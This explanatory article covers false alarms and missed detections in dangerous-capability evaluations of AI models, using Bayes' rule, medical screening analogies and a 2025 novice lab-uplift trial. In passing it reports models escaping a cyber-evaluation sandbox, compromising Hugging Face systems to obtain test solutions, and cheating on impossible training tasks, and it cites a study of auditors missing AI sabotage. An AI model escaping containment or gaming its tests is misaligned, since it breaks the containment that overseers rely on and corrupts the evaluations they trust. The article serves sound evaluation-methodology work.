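# False alarms and missed detections when AI evaluations screen for rare dangerous capabilities

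## How a screening test can be accurate and still mostly wrong

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists what such tests look for: knowledge that helps with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, skill at psychological manipulation, and the ability to do AI research or to act autonomously. The developer picks a cutoff and flags any model that scores at or above it. The developer then treats the flagged model as dangerous and adds safeguards, such as filters on what it will answer, limits on who may use it, or tighter security around its files.

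The score is only indirect evidence of whether the model has the capability. A model has the capability if its ability reaches the capability threshold, the level at which the developer's policy requires more safeguards. One developer's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, describes a well-known set of questions about weapons-related knowledge as a "proxy evaluation for hazardous knowledge". A proxy can flag a model that lacks the capability, which is a false alarm, or clear a model that has it, which is a missed detection. The Singapore Consensus mentions a system that reliably gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which people found out only after its release.

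Medicine has lived with this problem for much longer, in mammograms and blood tests, and its arithmetic carries over without change.

### One test and 2,000 models

The numbers in this example are invented, because no developer appears to have published measured error rates for a dangerous capability evaluation across many models. Suppose 2,000 models go through the same evaluation and 20 of them have the capability. (This is far more models than any single developer tests, but it makes the counts come out whole.) The evaluation flags 90% of the models that have the capability and clears 95% of those that lack it.

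| Invented example | Has the capability | Lacks the capability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 99 | 117 |
| Cleared | 2 | 1,881 | 1,883 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

When people call a test accurate, they usually mean two figures, each calculated down one column of the table. Sensitivity is the share of models with the capability that the evaluation flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of models without the capability that the evaluation clears, here 1,881 of 1,980, or 95%. The other 5% is the false alarm rate. Prevalence, often called the base rate, is the share of all screened models that have the capability, here 20 of 2,000, or 1%.

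The rows give two different measures. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged models that have the capability, is 18 of 117, or 15.4%. The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of cleared models that lack it, is 1,881 of 1,883, or 99.9%.

So about 85% of the flags are false alarms, even though the test is right at least nine times in ten about either kind of model. This happens because the groups differ so much in size that 5% of 1,980 models is 99, while 90% of 20 is only 18. Better sensitivity would barely help. If the evaluation caught all 20 capable models, the PPV would be 20 of 119, or 16.8%. The false alarms all come from the models in the right-hand column, and only higher specificity would reduce them.

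Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. *Accuracy and Predictive Values* (Eisenberg, 1995) defines it as correct results divided by total results, which here is 1,899 of 2,000, or about 95%. A "test" that cleared every model without looking at it would score higher, with about 1,980 of 2,000 correct, or 99%, but would miss every dangerous model.

A flag is still useful evidence. It raises the chance that a randomly chosen model has the capability from 1 in 100 to more than 1 in 7, which may well justify safeguards, depending on how much harm each kind of error would do. A clear result changes the probability less, raising the chance that the model is harmless from 99% to 99.9%.

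The same problem arises with software that detects AI-written essays, and *Who Wrote This?* (2026) works through nearly the same case. In its example, 100 out of 10,000 essays come from an AI. The detector catches 95 of these but also flags 495 of the 9,900 that humans wrote, so a flagged essay has about a 16% chance of being AI-written.

### The same sum in odds

Bayes' rule is the general formula for this kind of calculation, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. With 20 capable models and 1,980 others, the odds that a randomly chosen model has the capability are 20 to 1,980, or 1 to 99.

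Write C for "the model has the capability" and F for "the evaluation flags it". P(C | F), the probability of C given F, is the PPV. P(F | C) is the sensitivity. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(C | F) = P(F | C) × P(C) / P(F)

P(not C | F) = P(F | not C) × P(not C) / P(F)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one cancels P(F), the overall chance of a flag, which is the awkward quantity to work out. What remains is

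P(C | F) / P(not C | F) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(F | C) / P(F | not C)]

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is from a model with the capability than from one without it. For a flag it is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate: 90% / 5% = 18.

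In the invented example, the prior odds that a model has the capability are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio for a flagged result is 18, so the posterior odds are 18 to 99. That is 18 chances in 117, or the 15.4% in the table. The same calculation works for a clear result. A model with the capability is cleared 10% of the time and a model without it 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.105. Multiplying the prior odds by 0.105 gives odds of roughly 1 to 940 that a cleared model has the capability, which matches the table's 2 to 1,881.

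In the odds form, a flag is right more often than not only if the posterior odds exceed 1. With prior odds of 1/99, that requires a likelihood ratio above 99. If sensitivity stays at 90%, the false alarm rate must be below about 0.9%, which means a specificity above about 99.1%. A test with 95% specificity produces more than five times as many false alarms as that limit allows.

### Reading "95% specific" as "95% of flags are right"

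An evaluation with 95% specificity clears 95% of the models that lack the capability. It is a mistake to conclude that a flagged model is 95% likely to be dangerous, because that probability can't be calculated without the prevalence. People make the same mistake with sensitivity when they take "the evaluation flags 90% of dangerous models" to mean "90% of flagged models are dangerous", which confuses P(F | C) with P(C | F). Psychologists call the failure to take prevalence into account base-rate neglect.

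The most famous evidence for this error comes from physicians. About 95 out of 100 reportedly put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram near 75%, when the right answer was about 7.5%. The original source is *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (Eddy, 1982), a book chapter on how doctors decide whether to biopsy a breast mass. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* (Galloway, 2011) gives the inputs: the patient had a 1% risk of cancer before the mammogram, and the test had a sensitivity of 79.2% and a specificity of 90.4%. Those figures give 7.7%; the 7.5% comes from rounding them to 80% and 90%. The physicians' answer of 75% was close to the sensitivity, as one would expect if they had confused the chance of a positive result given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive result.

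Eddy's result is striking but thinly supported, since he described his respondents as "an informal group of approximately 100 physicians". More careful studies also find many errors, but much less agreement on the wrong answer. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reports that when he and Ulrich Hoffrage ran systematic experiments with German doctors, the most frequent answer was 90%, but answers ranged from 1% to 90%. Galloway gave British pathologists a similar problem with a correct answer of 7.5%. The 43 consultants who answered had a median estimate of 10%, which is close to correct, but a mean of 29.7%, because a cluster of them answered above 90%. About a third gave half the correct figure or less. Galloway's sample was small, and nearly half of the consultants who took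 the survey skipped the question, but those who answered don't seem to have all made the same mistake.

The cleanest case of the "95% specific" error is older than Eddy's chapter. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked physicians about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false positive rate. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, report that 45% of them answered 95% and only 18% gave the right answer, 2%. (The question left out the sensitivity. If the test catches every case, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.05 = 20, the prior odds are 1/999, and 20 to 999 is about 2%.)

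People's apparent blindness to prevalence depends partly on how researchers word the question. Johnson and Tubau note that critics have attacked base-rate neglect as a general explanation, partly because the typical errors change with the wording and partly because many people make the opposite mistake and answer with the base rate alone. When Cosmides and Tooby restated the 1978 problem as counts of people out of 1,000, 72% of their respondents got it right. Gigerenzer also uses counts to restate Eddy's problem. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, while about 95 of the healthy women also test positive, so 8 of 103 positives are real. He reports that 21% of a group of 150 gynaecologists understood what a positive result meant before an hour's lecture, and 87% did afterwards. The example of 2,000 models uses counts because they make such problems easier to understand.

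*Physician and nonphysician estimates of positive predictive value* goes further and attributes the error to the classic question itself, which gives people a sensitivity figure that they can mistake for the answer. The study instead gave 60 general practitioners and 84 MBA students two cases of an abnormal mammogram, one in a woman with symptoms and one in a woman without. Only 10% of the doctors ignored the base rate completely and gave both women the same chance of cancer, compared with 46% of the MBA students. The doctors knew that prevalence mattered but underestimated how much, on average putting the two chances 27 percentage points apart when the true gap was at least 55.

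Another error is to take prevalence into account but estimate it badly. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, practitioners overestimated the probability of disease by 2 to 10 times, mostly because their estimates were too high before any test result. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* surveyed 414 physicians and found a median estimate of 10% for the chance of breast cancer before testing, in a case where the evidence pointed to 0.2%. Someone who starts from 10% will end up with a probability that is far too high even if they apply Bayes' rule correctly. For AI evaluations, this error seems harder to fix than ignoring prevalence, because developers can quickly learn the formula but nobody has a table of how common dangerous capabilities are.

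### Whether anyone needs sensitivity and specificity

The econometrician Charles Manski thinks medical researchers mostly should not report sensitivity and specificity, the figures in the table's columns. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) argues that they "do not inform clinical decisions". A clinician has a test result and wants to know whether the patient is ill, but sensitivity is the chance that a patient known to be ill tests positive. The statisticians Altman and Bland made the same complaint in 1994. Similarly, an AI developer needs the PPV for a flagged model and the NPV for a cleared one.

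This point is right about the individual decision but less convincing for whoever designs the screening. A developer choosing between two evaluations, or a regulator deciding whether to rely on one, has good reason to ask what share of dangerous models would get through, which is one minus the sensitivity.

The stronger reply is practical, and Manski sets out most of it himself. To measure a PPV directly, researchers need test results and the true status of every case in a representative sample of the population they care about. True status is usually hard to establish, which is why they need the test. But researchers can often establish it for some special group, so they measure sensitivity and specificity there and assume that the two figures hold elsewhere. Given a prevalence for the new population, they can then use Bayes' rule to calculate predictive values. If they know the prevalence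 only within a range, Manski recommends reporting the corresponding range of predictive values instead of a single number.

The table shows why sensitivity and specificity can carry over to a different mix of models when PPV cannot. If we add another 20 models with the capability to the invented example, the evaluation should flag 18 of them and miss 2, doubling the left-hand column to 36 and 4. Sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity is unchanged, but PPV rises from 15.4% to 26.7% because it depends on the mix. Sensitivity and specificity hold steady as long as the new models resemble the old ones within each column.

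That condition often fails. In Galloway's example from pathology, a stain can look more sensitive and more specific in a study that compares a tumour with normal tissue than in one that compares two tumours that look alike under the microscope. AI evaluations can have the same problem. A developer that measured specificity on small, weak models, which fail nearly every question, would get a very high figure. Strong models that fall just short of the capability threshold would probably set off many more false alarms, and the result matters most for those models.

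## What a false alarm is when a test shows real ability

In the invented example of 2,000 models, 99 of the 117 flags are false alarms. There is an argument that for AI models the number should be zero. A mammogram can give a false alarm because the shadows it picks up often go with cancer but can also appear in healthy women. A capability test asks the model to do something, and a model that does it has shown that it can. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, write that when a system completes a task, this "conclusively establishes the presence of those capabilities". They treat each success as a lower bound on what the system can do, since evaluators may have failed to draw out more. On this view, a test can miss a capability but can't detect one that isn't there. Bova and colleagues make the same assumption in their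 theoretical model of capability testing, which has no false alarms.

If that were right, specificity would be 100%, the likelihood ratio of a flag would be infinite, and a flag would prove that a model had the capability, however rare the capability was. The only possible errors would be missed detections.

### Tasks that are the harm and tasks that stand in for it

The argument is sound when the task is the harmful act itself, or very close to it. Suppose evaluators build a copy of a company's network, and the model breaks in, moves from machine to machine and takes the data. Those are the steps of a real attack, on the same kind of software. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that this works better for cyber attacks than for other threats because the whole operation happens online, so there is no physical step for the test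 to leave out. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. This showed that the models' skills carried over to real networks.

Even a simulated network is slightly simpler than a real one. If no one is defending it, a pass shows only that the model can break into an undefended network. Evaluators can close that gap by adding defenders.

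Barnett and Thiergart concede that the argument fails when the task is a proxy for something else. A system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. Real attacks don't come from that set, so predicting how the system would perform in them requires the extra assumption that the questions are a good proxy.

Biology depends on that assumption far more than cyber security does. One of the best-known tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1% and the leading model 43.8%, but adds that such scores don't establish an ability to carry out experiments from start to finish. By May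 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, which says results like these influenced developers' decisions to add safeguards. The scores prove only that the models answer virology questions better than virologists do. The developers are worried about a malicious novice using a chatbot in a laboratory, and the test doesn't directly measure what such a person could do.

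### Three claims that a flag can make

A flag based on the virology test can mean that the model passed the test, that it has the skill the test is meant to measure, or that it would raise the chance of real harm. People easily infer each claim from the one before, but a model can pass the test without having the skill, and it can have the skill without raising the chance of real harm.

Checking whether the model really passed is mostly routine, but a grader may mark a vague or wrong answer as right. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, so a low cutoff can flag a model that passed by luck.

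A model can also pass a test without having the skill, by repeating questions and answers that leaked into its training text or by copying from an answer key it can reach. CSIS reports that at Hugging Face, the models were after solutions to the evaluation they were taking. A score built on stolen solutions does not show whether the model could have solved the problems, so a flag based on that score alone would be unsound. In this case the theft was better evidence of dangerous cyber ability than an honest score would have been, but only because the test was for hacking. Stealing the answers to a virology test would not show any skill in virology. CSIS also mentions models in training that were accidentally given impossible tasks and cheated on them. Evaluators could deliberately include a few tasks that have no honest solution and treat any pass on them as a sign of cheating.

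A score that reflects real ability can still overstate it, because test questions are tidier than the work they represent. *LABBench2* (2026) rebuilt an older set of biology research tasks so that models had to write out their own answers and find material in papers and files. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model. Some of the drop may be because the new tasks are harder, but a developer who had set a cutoff on the old version would have credited models with more research skill than they could use.

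Better tests can narrow this gap. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives models multi-step biology tasks with software tools, because question-and-answer tests show what a model knows but not whether it can use that knowledge. Leading models matched or beat human experts. In a real laboratory, o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, wrote a script that made a robot assemble DNA successfully. For that task the existence proof is valid again, because the DNA was physically assembled.

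Developers' policies go beyond a model's ability to the harm it could help people do. As *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports, OpenAI tracks whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Anthropic tracks whether its models "significantly help" people deploy such weapons. Both phrases describe uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Uplift depends on the user as well as the model. Even when a model can give the right answer, the user may not ask the right question, or may already have the answer from a search engine. Biology novices who took the virology test with AI help averaged 28%, which was higher than the experts' score but well below what the models scored alone.

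Uplift also depends on the type of task. Chan and colleagues cite a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In another study, which CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. Both effects are large, but they are for written work, and participants in these studies didn't have to grow anything.

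Even proven laboratory uplift would not raise the risk of harm by the same factor. The forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This is an informed guess, with no data behind the conversion from uplift to risk, but it suggests they think much else stands between being able to do the laboratory work and an actual outbreak.

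The PPV can depend heavily on which claim a flag is taken to support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98 of 100 flagged models really passed the test, 85 of those have the underlying skill, and 30 of those would help a novice enough to reach the capability threshold. The PPV is then 98% for passing, 85% for having the skill, and 30% for helping a novice that much. If the policy's threshold is about helping novices, 70 of the flags are false alarms, even though 55 of those 70 models have the skill the test was meant to measure. The existence-proof argument supports the claim that a model passed, and perhaps that it has the skill, but the safeguards are there because of models that would give novices that much help.

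### Why there is so little to check a flag against

To find out which flags are false, researchers need a reference standard, the best available way to establish whether a model has the capability. Doctors can check a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy. Nobody can run the equivalent test on a model, which would mean giving it to people who want to build a weapon and counting how many succeed.

Researchers therefore use harmless proxy tasks that resemble the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking the resemblance by measuring how similar the tasks are on several dimensions, then showing that results on the proxy predict results on other similar, safe tasks. They suggest requiring an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results on tasks not used to fit the prediction. The procedure is sensible, but the threshold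 is modest, because a proxy could meet it and leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. The dangerous task would also still be outside the tested range.

The closest thing to a confirmatory test is a randomized uplift trial, in which some participants get the model, others get only the internet, and everyone attempts the same laboratory work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account by a researcher who worked on the largest such trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't use a trial like this to decide whether to release it. The main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such a study, not money, since one well-known set of biology questions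 cost an estimated $2.9 million. The post recommends running a trial about every six months to check whether the cheaper tests that developers run on each model still measure the right thing.

Researchers have much more reason to run an expensive trial on a model that looks dangerous than on one that a test has cleared. In medicine, this selective checking is called verification bias, and it distorts both the false alarm and missed detection rates.

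Suppose that in the invented example researchers run trials on all 117 flagged models but on only 188 of the 1,883 cleared ones, about one in ten. There is about a four in five chance that neither of the two missed models is among the 188. In that case, the researchers find 18 models with the capability, all of them flagged, and calculate a sensitivity of 100% instead of the true 90%. They also find 287 models without it, of which the evaluation cleared 188, and calculate a specificity of 66% instead of the true 95%. They therefore overestimate how well the evaluation catches dangerous models and greatly underestimate how well it clears harmless ones. Their PPV is correct because they ran trials on every flagged model.

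If the researchers chose the 188 at random, they can count each one ten times and recover the correct specificity. Sensitivity is harder to recover, because the sample may leave out models the test missed, and weighting can't account for them. If the researchers check no cleared models, they can't recover either figure.

### A trial with 153 novices

The trial that METR's post describes is the closest thing to a reference standard for biological flags. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to an AI group, which could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to an internet group. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and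 a list of goals, but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The tasks used harmless materials but modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

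Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), and five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with anything from a large hindrance to a substantial help. Results on the separate tasks looked a little better for AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21.

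Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. For the core sequence, they estimated an uplift of 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

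Developers had already flagged some of the models in the trial. At the start, participants could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. Anthropic had put extra safeguards on Opus 4 when it released the model a month earlier. Participants could use GPT-5 from 7 August, the day OpenAI released it, for roughly the last 12 sessions. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* reports that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology, the level at which its policy calls for more safeguards, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for the last few sessions. All the models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, so those filters can't explain the weak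 result.

The trial cannot isolate whether any single flag was correct, because people could switch freely between models. It is also an example of verification bias. Hong and colleagues reasonably chose these models because they did well on biology benchmarks, so the trial provides no evidence about models that did badly.

### Were the flags false alarms?

Taken at face value, the trial suggests that the alarms were false. Models that outscored virologists on written tests did not help more novices complete the laboratory work. METR's post reports that the result surprised most domain experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), and that several of them lowered their estimates of the risk.

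The trial may have been too small to tell. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

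Those chances are the trial's statistical power, which is its sensitivity, so the odds form of Bayes' rule applies to it as to any other test. If AI makes no difference, the trial gives a non-significant result at least 95% of the time. If AI doubles the odds of success, the chance of a non-significant result is still 64%. The likelihood ratio is 64/95, or about 0.67. Someone who began by thinking a doubling and no effect equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. For a tripling, the ratio is 27/95 and the probability falls from 50% to about 22%. With the power the researchers had planned for, it would have fallen to about 10%. This calculation uses only the fact that the result was not significant. Since one fewer person succeeded in the AI group, the evidence against uplift is somewhat stronger than these figures suggest.

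Vaccaro and colleagues object to treating any non-significant result as a sign of safety. They want researchers to name the smallest uplift that would matter, such as fivefold, and then show that the effect is below it. By the fivefold standard, the trial is informative. Five times the internet group's rate would be 33%, or about 25 people in the AI group, and the actual number was four. The pooled intervals also lie well below five. But both intervals include a twofold uplift, so if that is the smallest uplift that matters, the results don't rule it out.

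Whether these flags were false alarms therefore depends on how much help counts as significant, which the policy wording quoted above does not specify. "Significantly help" could mean twofold or tenfold. Judging by this trial, mid-2025 models probably did not give novices a large advantage at this kind of laboratory work, so a developer who claimed a large advantage was probably wrong, while one who claimed a modest advantage might have been right. In 2025 the developers mostly claimed neither and said that they could no longer rule out the danger. A precautionary flag on a model that lacks the capability is still a false alarm, but it may have been a reasonable decision at the time.

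A different objection is that the trial measured the wrong thing, or measured it under conditions that were too hard. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls finishing the core tasks its "most demanding measure". METR points out that a trial combines what the model can do with how well the participants use it. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, even though the models could have used one to spot what was going wrong. Real attackers might practise for longer, or use tools that other people build on top of the model months after its release. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. But the trial was also easier in some ways, because the participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, and the cloning task was simpler than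 the real one.

The usual explanation for the weak result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up at the bench and that text conveys badly. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on tacit knowledge for protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support, since more than half of the people with only the internet kept human cells alive through three rounds of growth, which the researchers had expected to be much harder for beginners.

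The transcripts of the participants' conversations with the models point to another explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back over the DNA assembly task, which begins with a step that needs no manual skill at all: choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list. In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly, and only 12 went on to succeed, which made hands-on work look like the bottleneck. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, of which the right ones were only some. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and 4 more used the wrong method. That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, or 41%. (Those 29 may also have been the more capable participants, so 41% is probably generous as an estimate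 for everyone.)

This affects what kind of false alarm the flags were. If tacit knowledge was the barrier, the models had the skill but the users couldn't apply it, so the claim about skill was true but the claim about harm was false. If the models gave wrong advice on a step done entirely on a computer, they lacked part of the skill itself, and the benchmarks had overstated it. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both problems probably occurred, but the second is easier for a developer to fix by accident, by training a better model.

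Rodriguez and colleagues report that this has begun to happen. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes found in the transcripts, and they cope better with badly written questions. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, so the 2025 result can't show that a flag on a current model is false. Its figures for unaided novices will still be useful in the next trial. METR's post gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would now be easier to interpret. With 6.6% of the internet group finishing, that would mean about 22% of the AI group finishing, or 17 people compared with four in the 2025 trial.

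## How common the capability is among the models tested

The example of 2,000 models assumes a prevalence of 1%. Finding the real figure would require counting the models in the group and how many of them have the capability. The group could contain anywhere from three to three million models, depending on which ones qualify. Nobody appears to have published a count of the models with the capability for any group.

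### Which models to count

A reference class is the group over which statisticians calculate a share. The broadest one readily available is every model on a public repository such as Hugging Face, where people post and download models. Hugging Face (2026) reports more than 2 million public models in 2025, and its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 by late October 2026.

Many of these models could not help anyone do serious harm. The 30 entries at the top of the page that day included a speech generator, a document reader and a small model for forecasting time series. Four of the 30 were versions of a single DeepSeek model, one of them labelled "uncensored". Such duplication is normal. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a surge in organisations that compress, fine-tune or repackage other developers' models. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report of 151,448 derivatives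 of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, nearly 5% of the October total.

Prevalence depends on whether copies are counted, because a copy of a dangerous model is probably dangerous too. Suppose a repository has 10,000 entries, made up of 100 original models and their copies. If the only models with the capability are one original and its 1,999 copies, prevalence is 1% among originals but 20% among entries. An evaluation that wrongly flags an original will probably flag most of its copies too, and those extra flags add almost no evidence.

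A narrower class is every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risk". Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists 33 models above that threshold up to mid-2025, and 22 more that it can't rule out. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP.

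These counts leave out copies, but they have other problems. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, though Epoch AI concedes that some such variants could be significant in their own right. When a developer doesn't disclose enough about training, Epoch AI often estimates the training computation from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. Three of the 33 models (Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3) generate video and wouldn't help a novice grow a virus. The count of 33 is also out of date, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable count for 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months.

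The narrowest class, new flagship models from leading developers, is very small. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training computation when it came out. It gives a historical median of three notable models a year under a slightly different definition, which counts models that used more than a tenth of the computation of the largest training run. In a class of three, prevalence can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

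No public count in any of these classes covers the models that developers keep to themselves, which may include their most capable ones.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose that ten models in each of the larger classes have the capability. The ten may differ between classes, since many leading models are not on Hugging Face. The figure of ten is invented, but the counts below are real. The evaluation again has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

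| Models counted | Number | Prevalence if ten have the capability | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on Hugging Face, October 2026 | 3,192,960 | 0.0003% | 0.006% |
| Models above 10²³ FLOP, May 2025 | at least 324 | 3% | 36% |
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, mid-2025 | 33 | 30% | 89% |

A single model can belong to all three classes, so a tester who flags it needs to know which PPV applies. The usual advice is to use the narrowest class with decent data, because using a wider one discards information the tester has. A developer who knows that its model is among the most capable in the world has no reason to use a figure that also covers speech generators. But narrow classes contain few models, so their figures are the least reliable.

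### PPV and NPV at four prevalences

The next table keeps the same evaluation and changes only the prevalence. The counts are for 10,000 models.

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed detections | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1 | 1.8% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15.4% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 100 | 66.7% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 500 | 94.7% | 90.5% |

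The likelihood ratio of a flag is 18 in every row, so a flag is more likely right than wrong when the prior odds exceed 1 to 18, meaning that more than 1 in 19 models (about 5.3%) have the capability.

A regulator who screens thousands of assorted models is probably near the top of the table. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it gets about 509 flags, 500 of them false. Checking every flag with a laboratory trial like the $1.9 million one with 153 novices would cost almost $1 billion. The regulator therefore needs either a cheap follow-up test or a way to narrow the group of models before screening, which is one use of a compute threshold. When it clears a model, that result is very reliable, but mostly because 99.9% of the models were harmless to begin with.

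Prevalence may be high among models like a laboratory's next flagship. At a prevalence of 50%, a flag is almost certainly right, but nearly one in ten clear results is wrong. At 90%, a flag would be right 99.4% of the time, but 49% of clear results would be missed detections. Even if the regulator and the laboratory use exactly the same test, the regulator should be suspicious of its flags and the laboratory of its clear results.

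It is rare to see this happen in real data, because people who run a detector usually can't tell which of its detections are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found an exception in finance. They had a detector that looked for sudden moves in the price of US stock-index futures and treated each one as a sign of a major economic announcement. Official calendars showed which announcements were real. Huang and colleagues compared the detector's results on three sets of dates:

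- On 140 dates from the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, all of which had a real announcement, none of the detections were false.
- On 200 first Fridays of the month, when the US jobs report usually comes out, 82% of the dates had a real announcement and 9.0% of the detections were false.
- On 1,569 business days on which inflation figures might have come out, 10.5% had a real announcement and 81.7% of the detections were false.

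On the third set, 18.3% of the detector's detections were right, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule predicted. Someone who had checked the detector only on the first two sets would have expected about 95.5%.

That prediction used the detector's actual sensitivity on the third set, which was about 66%, compared with 90% on the Federal Reserve dates. Even with the 90% figure, Bayes' rule would have predicted about 23%, much closer to the truth than 95.5%.

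The Federal Reserve dates also show how a badly chosen trial can hide a bad detector. Huang and colleagues put the detector's false alarm rate at about 36%, which is very high, but it couldn't give a false alarm on these dates because every announcement was real. Similarly, a developer who tests an evaluation only on models that everyone agrees are dangerous will learn nothing about its specificity.

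Low prevalence is a problem for human judgement as well as for automated tests. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured human auditors' error rates in an experiment. They calculate that if those rates carried over and 1% of AI research transcripts involved sabotage, only about 1.6% of the auditors' flags would be correct.

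### Why prevalence changes

The prevalence of a disease often changes slowly enough that last year's figure is still useful. Dangerous capabilities can spread among AI models much faster, because developers keep improving their models, and scores on tests such as the virology questions keep rising. A capability that only one model has this year could be common among new flagship models next year.

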